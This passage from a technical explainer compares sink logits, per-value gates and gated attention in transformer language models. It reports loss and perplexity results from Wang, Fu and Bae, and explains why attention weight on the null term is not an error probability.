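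A sink logit reduces all the attention weights by the same factor, so it cannot remove one token's contribution and keep another's. A gate can, because it multiplies each value vector by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the vector itself:

g_j = sigmoid(w · v_j + c)

Here w and c are learned separately for each head. Suppose two tokens have attention weights of 0.5 each, and their gates are 0.9 and 0.1. The output is then 0.45 v_1 + 0.05 v_2. The gates halve the total weight and change the ratio between the tokens from 1:1 to 9:1. A sink logit could also halve the total, but it would leave the ratio at 1:1.

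Wang calls the first effect abstention and the second noise filtering. Adding a gate to models that already had a sink logit lowered the loss by a further 0.0036 at 10 million parameters and 0.0089 at 350 million. He attributes this whole reduction to filtering, but the gate also changes the size of the output, and he acknowledges that the loss alone cannot separate filtering from that change.

He also added values from unrelated text to the shortest quarter of each head's value vectors. At a moderate strength, this raised the loss by 0.110 in the ordinary 124-million-parameter model, 0.021 with a sink logit, 0.029 with a gate and 0.020 with both. The sink logit helped because, with it, the model gave the corrupted vectors only 20% of its attention weight, compared with 36% in the ordinary model. At the highest strength, the gate helped more. The loss rose by 1.89 with the gate, 3.16 with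 the sink logit and 4.95 in the ordinary model.

Gated attention, used in the language model Qwen3-Next, instead multiplies a head's whole output by a sigmoid computed from the current token's features. The gate can therefore bring the output close to zero based directly on the input, but it cannot filter out individual tokens.

### Results on larger models

Two studies compared these designs on models with up to 3 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues trained theirs on text in the usual way, while Bae and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate larger ones. In the table, bits per byte is the cross-entropy per byte of text. C4 is a collection of web pages. Lower is better for both measures.

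| Study | Parameters | Measure | Ordinary | Sink logit | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 0.6 billion | Bits per byte | 0.8152 | 0.8123 | 0.8176 |
| Fu and colleagues | 1 billion | Bits per byte | 0.7591 | 0.7583 | 0.7572 |
| Fu and colleagues | 2 billion | Bits per byte | 0.7243 | 0.7226 | 0.7232 |
| Bae and colleagues | 0.5 billion | Perplexity on C4 | 71.7 | 81.5 | not reported |
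| Bae and colleagues | 1 billion | Perplexity on C4 | 61.9 | 68.3 | 56.6 |
| Bae and colleagues | 3 billion | Perplexity on C4 | 44.9 | 48.5 | 44.6 |

The sink logit lowered the loss by 0.1% to 0.4% in the first study. In the second, it did not improve the training loss and clearly raised perplexity on C4. Average accuracy on other tests rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points in the first study and by 0 to 0.8 points in the second. Fu and colleagues' claim that gated attention is the best design at every model size holds only with an additional loss that spreads the work across heads. Without that loss, the sink logit had higher average accuracy than gated attention at 1 and 2 billion parameters.

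A sink logit is therefore better justified for reducing attention sinks than for lowering the loss.

### Attention weight is not a probability of error

The formula is the same as for a classifier with a null class, but the weight on the added term is the share of one head's attention, at one token in one layer, that goes to no token. It does not estimate the chance that an input is unfamiliar or that an answer is wrong. In gpt-oss-20b, this share averages 34% to 48% on ordinary Wikipedia text. For example, a head that responds to apostrophes should contribute little at most other tokens, however easy the next word is to predict.

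Training adjusts the sink logit b together with all the other parameters to predict the next token, without giving b its own target such as the share of outliers. When a head contributes nothing, the token's existing features and the other heads still determine the prediction. Miller proposed changing only the softmax inside attention. The softmax at the end of the network keeps its usual denominator, so its probabilities still add up to 1 over the vocabulary.

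The added term could still affect calibration indirectly, because it changes the features from which the network computes its final logits. None of these studies measured that effect; they report only loss, perplexity and accuracy. A direct test would compare the ECE of next-token probabilities in pairs of models that differ only in their attention, like Wang's.
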